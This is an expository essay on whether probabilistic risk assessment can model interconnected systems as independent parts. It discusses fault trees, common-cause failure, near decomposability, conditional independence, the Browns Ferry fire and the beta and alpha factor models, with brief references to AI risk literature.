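# Complex-systems critiques of risk assessment: can interconnected systems be modelled as independent units?

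## The critique and the method it attacks

Risk assessment estimates how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. Its most formal version is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, then calculate the probability of each from the probabilities of simpler events, such as a stuck valve. People now reason in a similar way about pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced AI. Critics from systems theory, ecology and the study of global catastrophes object that this approach breaks the world into separate parts, when much of the danger comes from the connections between them.

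Gideon Futerman makes a compact version of the objection in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022), a talk at a conference of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Futerman studies how solar geoengineering might raise or lower existential risk, a term he uses broadly for human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and catastrophes of similar scale. He contrasts two ways of studying existential risk. In the "simple" approach, researchers pick out the most important hazards, treat them "quasi-independently", estimate how much each adds to the total risk, and look for neglected remedies. They use forecasts, toy models and causal chains that end in a definite "kill mechanism". Futerman sees the same separation of hazards in how institutions group people. A Cambridge summer fellowship he attended divided its fellows among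 AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and a miscellaneous group.

The "complex" approach starts with the network in which hazards cause damage. A hazard is only one component of risk, along with vulnerability, exposure and how people respond. In Futerman's example of a person with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room is the exposure. He also imagines a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of international trade. Governments cut transport to stop it, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines, and only the combination causes collapse. Futerman thinks there is no good way to decide whether a list of separate risks should put this one under pandemics or under climate.

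Futerman calls the simple approach incomplete rather than wrong, and compares it to Newtonian physics. He borrows a picture of risks as a network from the existential-risk researcher Anders Sandberg. In this picture, only the complex approach works in the densely connected core, researchers can study how a few hazards compound in the surrounding region, and hazard-by-hazard analysis works well in the far periphery. (The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Futerman criticises, replied under the talk that both approaches are worth having.) Futerman thinks it is probably a matter of axioms whether most of the danger sits in the core or the periphery. This leaves a lot to axioms, because the answer determines how much the simple approach misses.

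### The argument in four premises

The general argument does not depend on extinction or on effective altruism. It runs as follows.

1. The systems that matter are interdependent.
2. They respond non-linearly, so that a small disturbance can have a large effect and two disturbances together can do more harm than the sum of each alone.
3. Risk assessment treats the parts of these systems as independent and their effects as additive.
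4. Such models therefore mislead, usually by understating the risk.

Interdependence and non-linearity matter much more for some hazards than for others. *Resilience* (2026), a paper on how systems break down and recover, contrasts shocks that come from outside a system with failures that the system helps to produce. An earthquake comes from outside. It can flatten a city, but the city's collapse does not affect the chance of the next earthquake, so an insurer can estimate the frequency of earthquakes first and the damage afterwards. In other cases a system creates the conditions for its own failure, as when the failure of a few members feeds back on the rest and a cascade develops. The frequency of the shock then depends on how the system behaves.

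Recent writing on AI largely takes for granted that traditional risk assessment assumes independence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates risks that arise through linear causal pathways from those that arise through non-linear ones. It recommends "traditional risk management techniques" only for the linear risks. For the others, it turns to methods in the tradition of Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson, whose work concerns accidents that arise from interactions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes quantitative risk modelling as splitting a threat scenario into steps, assigning each a probability and aggregating them, and opts instead for methods designed around interactions between components. These descriptions are fair, but splitting a scenario into steps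 does not require assuming that the steps are independent, since the probability assigned to the third step can be its probability given that the first two have happened.

The four premises can lead to a weak conclusion, that assessors should add other methods to the ones they use, or a strong one, that risks of this kind cannot usefully be quantified at all. Futerman states the weak conclusion, but parts of his talk are closer to the strong one. He describes the world as "so chaotic we can never fully or even nearly fully understand it", and he prefers foresight exercises to forecasting. In these exercises, experts write diverging storylines of the future without assigning probabilities. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), an earlier critique of the same field, is closer to a call for reform. It calls existing approaches "not yet fit for purpose" and lists developing comprehensive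 tools for risk assessment among the field's challenges.

If the premises are true, the weak conclusion follows. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that nobody can estimate or even bound the interactions a model leaves out. It also fits poorly with premise 4, because anyone who says that models usually understate a risk must have some idea of how large the risk is. A critic who thinks the risk cannot be estimated can call a model's number unfounded, but has no basis for calling it too low.

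Futerman also acknowledges a practical difficulty. Solar geoengineering would reduce some contributions to existential risk and increase others, so a rule of playing safe does not show which option to choose. He wants to compare the contributions in both directions, but is unsure that good methods for doing so exist yet. The comparison need not produce precise probabilities, but it does require judging whether the increases or the reductions are larger, and the strong conclusion would seem to rule out such judgments.

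### How probabilistic risk assessment works

The usual starting point is a definition by two nuclear risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole set of triplets,

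$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N.$$

They disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death, though the risks are clearly different. They preferred a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much, and then a family of such curves to show how unsure the analyst is. They also required that scenarios be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears under two headings. This lets an analyst add up the probabilities of scenarios without assuming independence.

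Analysts mostly use two kinds of diagram to fill in the triplets. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree runs backward from an unwanted event, using AND and OR to show which combinations of simpler failures would produce it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large study to use both was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

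Suppose, for example, that a plant loses its normal cooling about once in ten years. It then relies on an emergency system with two pumps, A and B, either of which is enough by itself, and a control signal, C, that starts them. The event tree begins with the loss of normal cooling. It branches first on whether emergency cooling starts and, if it does not, again on whether the operators restore it in time. The fault tree supplies the probability for the first branch. Its top event is "emergency cooling fails". Under that is an OR gate, because the system fails if both pumps fail or if the signal fails. An AND gate joins the two pump failures, because both pumps must fail before cooling is lost this way.

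A cut set is any combination of basic failures that causes the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {C}. Pump A and the signal failing together would also stop the cooling, but that combination is not minimal because the signal failure alone is enough. In a real plant, the list of minimal cut sets is often more useful than the final number because it shows engineers which combinations to design out.

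Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual on the subject, work through a tree of exactly this shape. Its probability is

$$P(\text{cooling fails}) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(C) - P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C).$$

The subtraction is there because the case in which all three fail has been counted twice. Up to this point nobody has assumed anything about how the failures relate. Nor does the next line, which uses the rule that the probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first:

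$$P(\text{cooling fails}) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) + P(C) - P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the probabilities that A, B and C fail when the plant needs them. Independence enters only now, when the analyst replaces $P(B \mid A)$ with $b$ and $P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$ with $c$:

$$P(\text{cooling fails}) = ab + c - abc.$$

If each pump fails one time in a hundred and the signal fails one time in ten thousand, then $ab$ is 0.0001, $c$ is 0.0001, and $abc$ is 0.00000001. The total is 0.00019999, or about one failure in 5,000 demands. The $abc$ term is so small that analysts usually drop it and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets.

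In the next case, the tree stays the same and the signal is still independent of the pumps. Only the probability that B fails given that A has failed changes.

| P(B fails given A fails) | P(both pumps fail) | P(cooling fails) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pumps never fail together) | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 (independence) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 1 (the pumps always fail together) | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

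If the same crew occasionally made the same mistake on both pumps, the third row might be about right, and the system would be five and a half times as likely to fail as it would be if the pumps failed independently. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In the bottom row, the second pump adds no protection, although each pump on its own is as reliable as before.

A safeguard's chance of failing can also depend on how the previous safeguard failed. Suppose that operators fail to restore cooling one time in ten. Multiplying along the event tree gives 0.1 losses of normal cooling a year, times 0.0002, times 0.1, which is 0.000002 accidents a year. But operators can start a working pump by hand if the signal has failed, and can do little if both pumps have broken. If they fail one time in ten after a lost signal and every time after a double pump failure, the frequency is $0.1 \times (0.0001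 \times 0.1 + 0.0001 \times 1)$, or 0.000011 a year. This is again about five and a half times the naive figure, and the calculation is still ordinary PRA.

### Where the third premise fails and where it holds

The premise that risk assessment treats parts as independent is partly false as stated. PRA combines failures using logic that allows for conditional probabilities. As early as 1981, the appendix to Kaplan and Garrick's paper gave one formula for combining the frequencies of independent scenarios and another for dependent ones. NRC's *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, the regulator's official definition of the method, lists "system interactions" among the things PRA is meant to help NRC staff understand.

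Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, goes further and makes the same criticism of qualitative assessment, the kind that ends in words like "small" or "serious". She argues that it generally fails to account for dependencies. An earthquake, for example, shakes every component of a building at once, and an analyst has to represent that link explicitly. She is a long-standing practitioner of the quantitative method and offers no head-to-head comparison, so this is informed opinion. It does identify a problem with the weak conclusion, which is that adding methods that use no numbers will not by itself show how much a dependency matters, even where it helps people notice that there is one.

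The objection to adding losses together is also weaker than it looks. The expected value of a sum of losses equals the sum of the expected losses, whether or not the losses are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this point to deny that systemic risk must always be non-additive, on the condition that each expected loss is the one that holds inside the interacting system. For example, the losses from a drought in a year of peace and open trade are the wrong figure to add to the losses from a war. An analyst who takes each number from an isolated scenario and then adds them does make the mistake that critics complain of, but makes it when estimating the losses rather than when adding them.

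Futerman's simple approach also differs from engineering PRA. It starts from a list of hazards, whereas a fault tree starts from the loss and works back to whatever could cause it. In the discussion under Futerman's talk, one commenter praised Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's research on how island nations would cope with catastrophes. Boyd and Wilson found that New Zealand produces plenty of food but moves it by road, and that it has closed its only oil refinery. The commenter doubted that a simple model would have been enough to identify this, and a chapter on each hazard might well have missed it. A fault tree with "food does not reach the cities" at the top would have included fuel among the causes. Some of what critics want from a systemic approach is therefore already available in the older engineering method, which existential-risk researchers have not used much.

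Still, the critics have a case, because independence is the default. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that, in the standard calculation, the probability of a minimal cut set is "simply the product" of the probabilities of its basic events. This is the $ab$ of the pump example, which includes no conditional probability. They give the general rule a chapter earlier in the same handbook and tell analysts to model shared causes separately for redundant active components. But analysts have to add the dependency themselves. If they do not know about it, or have no data on it, the software will multiply the probabilities as if the events were independent.

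The direction of the resulting error depends on how the system is built. Assuming independence understates the risk for the two pumps because either one is enough, so the system fails only when both fail. If the plant needed both pumps, cooling would fail when either did, with probability 0.0199 under independence but only 0.01 if the pumps always failed together. The independent calculation would then overstate the risk by a factor of about two. So "usually by understating" is a fair description of models of backup systems, on which safety cases tend to rest, but not of models of interconnected systems in general. Futerman himself gives an example in which the interaction may reduce the harm. He considers a nuclear war that puts soot into the stratosphere and also ends a geoengineering programme, which would cause sudden warming. He thinks the geoengineering would probably moderate the effects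 slightly.

The remaining dispute is over which dependencies an assessment actually captures, and the most useful evidence is in the engineers' own ground rules, such as the one for feedback. If a controller sends signals to an engine and the engine sends readings back, a fault tree that traced the causes faithfully would be circular, listing the controller's failure among its own causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut the loop by counting only the internal failures of whichever system sent the signal. The tree can then be solved, but it no longer represents a controller and an engine that push each other step by step into a dangerous state while neither is broken.

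Their handbook also advises against modelling errors of commission, meaning actions that nobody foresaw, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. The tree includes an operator forgetting to start pump B, but generally not an operator misreading a gauge and switching off a working pump. Analysts also normally leave out conditions outside a component's design limits, unless they can justify including them. These rules are a sensible way to keep a model finite, but they also exclude many of the interactions that systems theorists worry about most. Estimating $P(B \mid A)$ more carefully cannot account for an event that is missing from the tree.

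Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection in its general form. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, so that the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point about the method but not the inference that reactors should not be built, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. That reply works only so far as the gaps are of similar size, and a novel technology may well have a larger one than a familiar technology. They also proposed adding a category called "other" to the list, to hold every scenario not yet imagined, and estimating its frequency by Bayes' theorem from the fact that nothing in it had yet happened. (Ord's list of existential risks has an entry of this kind, for unforeseen risks of human origin, at 1 in 30.)

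The proposal makes the gap visible, but there is little evidence behind it. Suppose an analyst starts by treating all frequencies of "other" accidents as equally plausible. After 1,000 plant-years without one, the analyst should still see a one-in-twenty chance that the frequency is above 0.003 a year, which is more than 250 times the 0.000011 calculated for the cooling system. Getting a lower figure requires prior beliefs about how well people understand the plant. Such beliefs may be reasonable for a reactor, because engineers have run its components for decades. Jackson and colleagues think they are much harder to justify for large language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that are difficult to specify beforehand.

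As a rule of thumb, Stamatelatos and colleagues treat computed probabilities of one in a billion or less as "fictitious". They say such results generally mean only that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the accident to happen, a point that a systems theorist could also have made.

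## Non-linear, coupled, dependent: three properties the critique runs together

Connection, non-linearity and statistical dependence are separate properties, and none of them implies either of the others. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities of two pumps assumes that the failures are statistically independent. Critics often object that the pumps belong to a connected system, or that the system is non-linear, but neither fact shows that the multiplication is wrong.

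A response $f$ is linear if $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for any two inputs, so doubling an input doubles the effect. Two parts are coupled if the rule for how one of them changes includes the state of the other, as in $\dot{x}_1 = F(x_1, x_2)$, where a change in $x_2$ changes the value of $F$. Two events are statistically dependent if $P(A \text{ and } B) \neq P(A)P(B)$, so learning that one occurred changes the probability of the other. Linearity and coupling are properties of a mechanism, while dependence is a property of a probability distribution and can therefore appear or vanish when the analyst learns something new.

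### Pendulums, a chaotic equation and a flood

Take two identical pendulums and join them with a weak spring. If someone pulls one aside and lets go, its swing gradually passes to the other pendulum and back again, so the two are clearly coupled. For small swings, their displacements $x_1$ and $x_2$ obey

$$\ddot{x}_1 = -\omega^2 x_1 - \kappa(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \ddot{x}_2 = -\omega^2 x_2 - \kappa(x_2 - x_1),$$

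where $\omega^2$ represents the pull of gravity and $\kappa$ the strength of the spring. These equations are linear. Adding them gives an equation for the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$, and subtracting them gives one for the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$:

$$\ddot{s} = -\omega^2 s, \qquad \ddot{d} = -(\omega^2 + 2\kappa)\,d.$$

The equation for $s$ does not contain $d$, and vice versa, so the sum and the difference move as two independent units, each oscillating at its own constant frequency.

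The same example shows that dependence varies with the choice of units. If the pendulums are released from rest at positions drawn independently from the same bell curve, their sum $s$ and difference $d$ are statistically independent and stay so. The pendulums' positions also start out independent, but they become dependent once the pendulums swing, because the spring makes each one's motion depend on where the other started. An engineer who wants to know whether the left pendulum will hit a wall can still model $s$ and $d$ separately and then calculate its position as $x_1 = (s + d)/2$. With large swings, the equations are no longer linear, and $s$ and $d$ can't be modelled separately.

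Non-linearity, for its part, does not require more than one unit. The logistic map takes a number between 0 and 1 and replaces it with

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n).$$

Small errors roughly double at each step, so an error of one in a million grows to the size of the whole range after about twenty steps. The map is chaotic even though it is not coupled to anything else. It also produces a kind of independence. If the first number comes from the map's long-run distribution and an observer records only whether each number is above one half, the record is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses, although each number completely determines the next.

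Fault trees are non-linear too. In the cooling system described earlier, losing one pump does no harm, but losing both stops the cooling. This is non-linear in the sense of the critique's premise 2, but the pumps may still fail independently.

Suppose two machines are in separate buildings with no link between them. A flood wrecks both in one year out of a hundred. In other years, each machine fails with probability 0.01, independently of the other. Each machine then has a 0.0199 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying the two chances, as if the failures were independent, gives about 0.0004, but the true probability that both fail is 0.0101, about 25 times as high. In this simplest form of common-cause failure, learning that one machine has failed raises the probability that the other has also failed from 2% to 51%, although neither machine can affect the other.

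The size of the error follows from a short formula. Let $\beta$ be the probability of the shared condition. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the probabilities that machine A fails with and without it, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ the same for machine B. Then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B) = \beta(1 - \beta)(a_1 - a_0)(b_1 - b_0).$$

Assuming independence understates the chance of losing both machines if the condition makes both failures more likely, and overstates it if the condition makes one failure more likely and the other less. For example, a dry, sunny year might reduce a hydroelectric dam's output but increase that of solar panels. *ANCHOR* (2026) derives a special case of the formula for language models that combine several pieces of evidence. Treating evidence with a shared source as independent can make their conclusions overconfident.

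### Wholes and sums

The critique's holism owes much to general systems theory, a mid-twentieth-century movement that looked for principles common to physical, biological and social systems. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, one of its founders, said that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. He meant that the characteristics of isolated parts cannot explain those of the whole, though someone who also knew how the parts were related might be able to derive the whole's behaviour. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon was more sceptical of the movement but took a similar view in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He thought the slogan was true in a practical sense, because working out the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction is "not a trivial matter".

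Holism of this kind rules out studying each part alone and adding up the results. That excludes fewer methods than critics of risk assessment sometimes suppose. A fault tree, for example, also describes how the parts are related, which is the extra information von Bertalanffy thought necessary.

The philosopher William Wimsatt made the idea of a mere sum more precise in his 1986 essay "Forms of Aggregativity". On his account, a property of a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts if it meets four conditions:

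- It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
- It changes only in amount when someone adds or removes parts.
- It stays the same when someone divides the system into different pieces and puts it back together.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Total mass meets all four. Most other properties fail at least one, and the same system can have properties of both kinds.

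The two pumps show that this has little to do with statistical dependence. If each fails one time in a hundred, independently of the other, the chance of losing cooling through them is about 200 times as high when the plant needs both as when either is enough. That chance depends on how the pumps are arranged, so it is not an aggregate, even though the pumps fail independently. The expected number of broken pumps, by contrast, is 0.02 in either arrangement, even if the pumps always fail together. So a critic who shows that a plant is more than the sum of its parts has not shown whether those parts fail independently.

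### Strong links within groups, weak links between them

Few systems consist of fully isolated parts, so an analyst has to judge how much interaction to ignore, and for how long. Simon addressed this with the idea of near decomposability, which he illustrated with an example from a 1961 paper he wrote with the economist Albert Ando. In the example, a building's outer walls let no heat through, good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

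Simon drew two approximations from this. In the short run, each group of parts behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them, but only through their aggregate behaviour. For example, once the cubicles in a room have reached about the same temperature, one thermometer is enough to measure the whole room.

A small version of the building shows where the approximations come from and how they fail. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows between cubicles in the same room at rate $r$, and between any two cubicles in different rooms at a lower rate $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the temperature difference between two cubicles in one room, and $M$ the difference between the average temperatures of the rooms. Then

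$$\dot{D} = -(2r + 2\varepsilon)D, \qquad \dot{M} = -4\varepsilon M.$$

If $r$ is 1 per hour and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 per hour, a temperature difference halves in about 21 minutes within a room and about 35 hours between rooms. An analyst can therefore model each room separately over an hour with little error. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.5, the half-lives are 14 minutes within a room and 21 minutes between rooms. The rooms now exchange heat almost as fast as they settle internally, so the analyst has to treat the building as a single system. If $\varepsilon$ equals $r$, the two rates are the same and dividing the building into rooms no longer helps.

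The period that a model covers therefore matters as much as the strength of the links. Estimates of existential risk often cover a century, which is long enough for even weak links between hazards to have an effect. If the long-run approximation holds, someone estimating the danger from a pandemic would need to model only a few aggregates, such as food stocks and the volume of trade, rather than every way in which climate change affects the world.

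Simon based his view that near decomposability is common partly on a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable modules of ten parts, then combines them. The other builds no modules and has to start again whenever a telephone call interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon inferred that complex things are much more likely to evolve if they have stable intermediate parts. The argument seems weaker for supply chains and computer networks, which people connect on purpose, often because the connections save money.

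He also noted exceptions. Very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, consumption in a real economy is strongly linked to most other sectors, and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. He thought that important systems that are not nearly decomposable, if they exist, may largely escape our observation and understanding. If he was right, that would weaken the past success of decomposition as evidence that the world is decomposable.

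Simon's result is about systems with fixed heat-flow coefficients, and such systems are linear. The result can fail when a system has thresholds. If waste paper in one room catches fire at a certain temperature, a slow leak of heat from next door may determine whether the building burns down. Ignoring a weak link can then cause a large error.

### Rabbits, foxes and colliding coins

Gases and ecosystems are not even nearly decomposable. What happens to a rabbit this week depends heavily on which foxes it meets. Yet scientists successfully model both by giving the individuals independent probabilities. The philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain why this works in his book *Bigger than Chaos* (2003). His shorter account, *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* (2005), gives the example of a population in which each rabbit has a 25% chance of being eaten in a month. Half of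 the survivors are female, and each female has two offspring on average. A population of 1,000 falls to 750 and then doubles, so it grows by 50% a month. Scientists can use this simple law without knowing where any rabbit is.

The calculation assumes that a rabbit's chance of dying may depend on large-scale facts, such as the number of foxes, but not on details, such as where the foxes are. It also assumes that the deaths of different rabbits are statistically independent. Both assumptions look false, since a rabbit next to a fox is in more danger than one a mile away, and a fox that has just eaten one rabbit may leave another alone.

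Strevens's defence begins with a coin toss in which the initial spin speed alone decides how the coin lands. A tiny change in speed changes the result, so the speeds that lead to heads form many narrow bands, which cover about half of any short range of speeds. Strevens calls this pattern microconstancy. Any reasonably smooth distribution of speeds spreads its probability almost evenly over neighbouring bands of heads and tails, so the chance of heads is about one half for any such distribution. An analyst can therefore estimate that chance without knowing the exact speed.

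Two coins with uncorrelated initial speeds can collide in mid-air and still land independently. Each pair of initial speeds is a point on a plane. Without a collision, the points at which both coins land the same way up form the dark squares of a chessboard. A collision that changes the speeds linearly stretches or tilts the board. A non-linear one bends it, but most physical interactions are nearly linear over a small enough area, so roughly half of each small area stays dark. The coins therefore still match about half the time, and seeing one land gives no clue about the other, even though they are coupled and the coupling can be non-linear. Sensitivity to small details, which critics often cite as a reason to distrust probabilities, makes the probabilities stable in this case.

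The argument holds only if the interactions magnify small differences. If the coins were stuck together with the same sides facing up, they would match every time. This corresponds to viewing the chessboard edge-on, an exception Strevens himself identifies. Investors who copy one another's sales in a panic are probably more like the stuck coins than the colliding ones.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond coins. Strevens argues in the book that ecosystems and gases have the right structure, but he admits in the article that applying the condition about near-linear interactions to predators and prey is largely "a matter of faith". *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, a critical blog post, calls the derivations sketchy, especially for rabbits, and questions whether anyone could complete them, since there are no precise laws of rabbit behaviour and no ecosystem is fully isolated.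 It also objects that Strevens sets aside the question of what his probabilities are. Filomeno (2014), in *Recensione di Strevens, Bigger than chaos*, considers the project a real advance but agrees with Werndl's *Book review* (2010) that some proofs are incomplete.

The blog post suggests a more modest reading, in which independence is a feature of a model that captures a robust pattern, and only needs to hold approximately. Approximate independence is probably enough for population ecology, which aims to predict averages. Risk assessment is more demanding because it often concerns the rare occasions when many things fail together.

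Suppose there are 10,000 rabbits, each with a 25% chance of dying each year. If the deaths are independent, about 2,500 will die, give or take 43. Now suppose foxes are plentiful in half of all years, and each rabbit's chance of dying is 40% in those years and 10% in the others. A rabbit's overall chance is still 25%, but either about 4,000 rabbits die or about 1,000 do. A larger population would reduce the proportional variation due to chance within a year, but not the variation due to foxes. Strevens's account allows for this, because his probabilities can depend on the number of foxes. An analyst who averages over good and bad years and then assumes independence would badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

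### Independence given a hidden variable

In a year of known type, the rabbits' deaths are independent. They are dependent only for someone who does not know which type of year it is. The machines are similar, since one failure tells an observer nothing more about the other machine once the observer knows whether there was a flood. This is conditional independence, and for a shared factor $Z$ it means that

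$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid Z) = P(A \mid Z)\,P(B \mid Z).$$

Researchers can sometimes test independence directly. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which eight language models each classified the same 20 prompts 100 times. Across prompts, the models' answers were correlated, because some prompts are harder than others for all of them. Within a single prompt, the answers looked independent. Only one of the 20 prompts failed a test of joint independence, about as many as expected by chance. The shared factor was the prompt, which the researchers could observe.

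Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove that a factor of this kind always exists on paper. Take any set of $m$ yes-or-no outcomes, with any pattern of dependence among them. Some hidden variable $z$, with at most $2^m$ possible values, makes the outcomes independent once its value is fixed:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m) = \sum_z P(z) \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \mid z).$$

Suppose that two coins always match, landing both heads half the time and both tails half the time. Before each toss, a card marked HH or TT is drawn with equal probability, and it determines how the coins land. Given the card HH, each coin lands heads with probability 1, so the probability of two heads is $1 \times 1$ and the coins are independent given the card. Once the card is known, seeing one coin gives no further information about the other. Adding cards marked HT and TH and adjusting the proportions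 can reproduce any other relationship between the two coins. The general proof works the same way, using the outcome itself as the hidden variable.

So an independent-unit model can represent an interconnected system, at least if the system's outcomes are yes-or-no events and the model may include a hidden variable. But the theorem is of little practical use to an analyst. To know how often each card comes up, the analyst must already know how often each combination of outcomes occurs, which is what the model was supposed to predict. Ten components need up to 1,024 cards. If the state of each component on each of ten days counts as a separate outcome, the construction may need $2^{100}$ cards, or about $10^{30}$, which is too many for any record of past failures to show how common each one is.

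The cards also don't explain anything. A flood has its own causes, and people can measure how often floods happen and build a wall against them. Once the wall is built, an engineer can use a lower flood probability to recalculate the chance of losing both machines. A card that only lists which machines failed gives the engineer no way to do this, even if it fits the past data perfectly.

A range of models with more or less hidden structure lies between the flood and the cards. Jo and colleagues show that giving the hidden variable more freedom can only reduce the remaining dependence, and that enough freedom removes it entirely. They observed this in experiments on language models. An analyst who keeps adding structure until the parts look independent has therefore learned little about whether they are. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the structure on theoretical grounds and checking whether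 the conclusion survives other reasonable choices.

A useful hidden variable is usually a simple one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes the errors of several language models with one shared factor. When every pair of models is equally correlated, each model $j$ has a score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is common to all the models, $\xi_j$ is noise specific to one, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two scores. A model makes an error when its score crosses a threshold. For ten models, this takes eleven numbers, one correlation and ten thresholds, where a full description of the joint probabilities takes 1,023. The price is an assumption about the form of the dependence, which may be least reliable for rare cases in which nearly every model fails.

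A model with independent units can account for most of a distribution and still miss most of the joint failures. *Hidden independence in unstructured probabilistic models* (Pearson, 2020) measures the largest share of a distribution that such a model can account for. For the two machines, this share is 99%, corresponding to the years without a flood. The remaining 1%, the flood years, accounts for about 99% of the cases in which both machines fail.

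## Failures that share a cause

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole where cables passed through a wall, and they used a candle to check for air leaks. The temporary seal caught fire. According to NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), a notice to other reactor operators, the workers tried to put out the fire on their side of the wall and apparently did not realise that a draught was spreading it on the other side. By the time anyone noticed, it had badly damaged cables that controlled Units 1 and 2.

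The plant had two separate trains of safety equipment, so that one could take over if the other failed. The fire damaged control cables for both, which the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes as unexpected. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Operators kept Unit 1 cool by lowering the pressure in the reactor and supplying water with pumps that normally did other jobs.

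An analyst who multiplied the failure probabilities of the two safety trains would have got a very small number and overlooked the fire. A model that included only the emergency systems would also have left out the improvised cooling that saved the reactor.

### From the beta factor to the alpha factors

It is best to include a known link, such as a shared cable route, in the fault tree. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends this wherever possible and reserves statistical corrections for significant shared causes that the tree does not show.

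The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which the nuclear risk analyst Karl Fleming proposed in the same year as the fire. Let $Q$ be the probability that a pump fails when the plant needs it. Suppose that a share $\beta$ of its failures come from causes that disable every pump in the group, and that the rest are independent. Two pumps then both fail if the shared cause strikes, with probability $\beta Q$, or if each fails for reasons of its own:

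$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2.$$

(The formula ignores the tiny chance that both things happen at once.) If $Q$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both pumps fail about once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million demands. Common failures are only a tenth of each pump's failures, but they make losing both pumps about a hundred times more likely.

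Adding a third identical pump changes only the second term, which becomes $\big((1-\beta)Q\big)^3$. The total falls by less than 1%, because the third pump does not protect against the shared cause. If the pumps failed independently, adding it would have cut the system's failure probability by a factor of a thousand.

This result depends on the assumption that a shared cause always disables the whole group. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a help page for commercial fault-tree software, describes the beta model as both the most basic option and the default. In reality a shared cause might disable two pumps out of three. The alpha-factor model allows for this by counting failure events according to how many components they take out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define

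$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j},$$

where $m$ is the number of components in the group and $n_k$ is the number of events in which exactly $k$ of them failed from the same cause. For two pumps, $\alpha_2$ is the share of failure events that take out both.

The counts come from reports that US nuclear plants file when equipment fails. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory turn the reports into counts. Two analysts review each event, a risk analyst checks the results for consistency, and outside experts review them again. Many events are ambiguous, so the analysts still have to use judgement. If two pumps were only degraded, or failed some days apart, they count the event as a fraction of a joint failure. They also have to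 estimate what an event at a plant with two pumps would have done at a plant with three or four.

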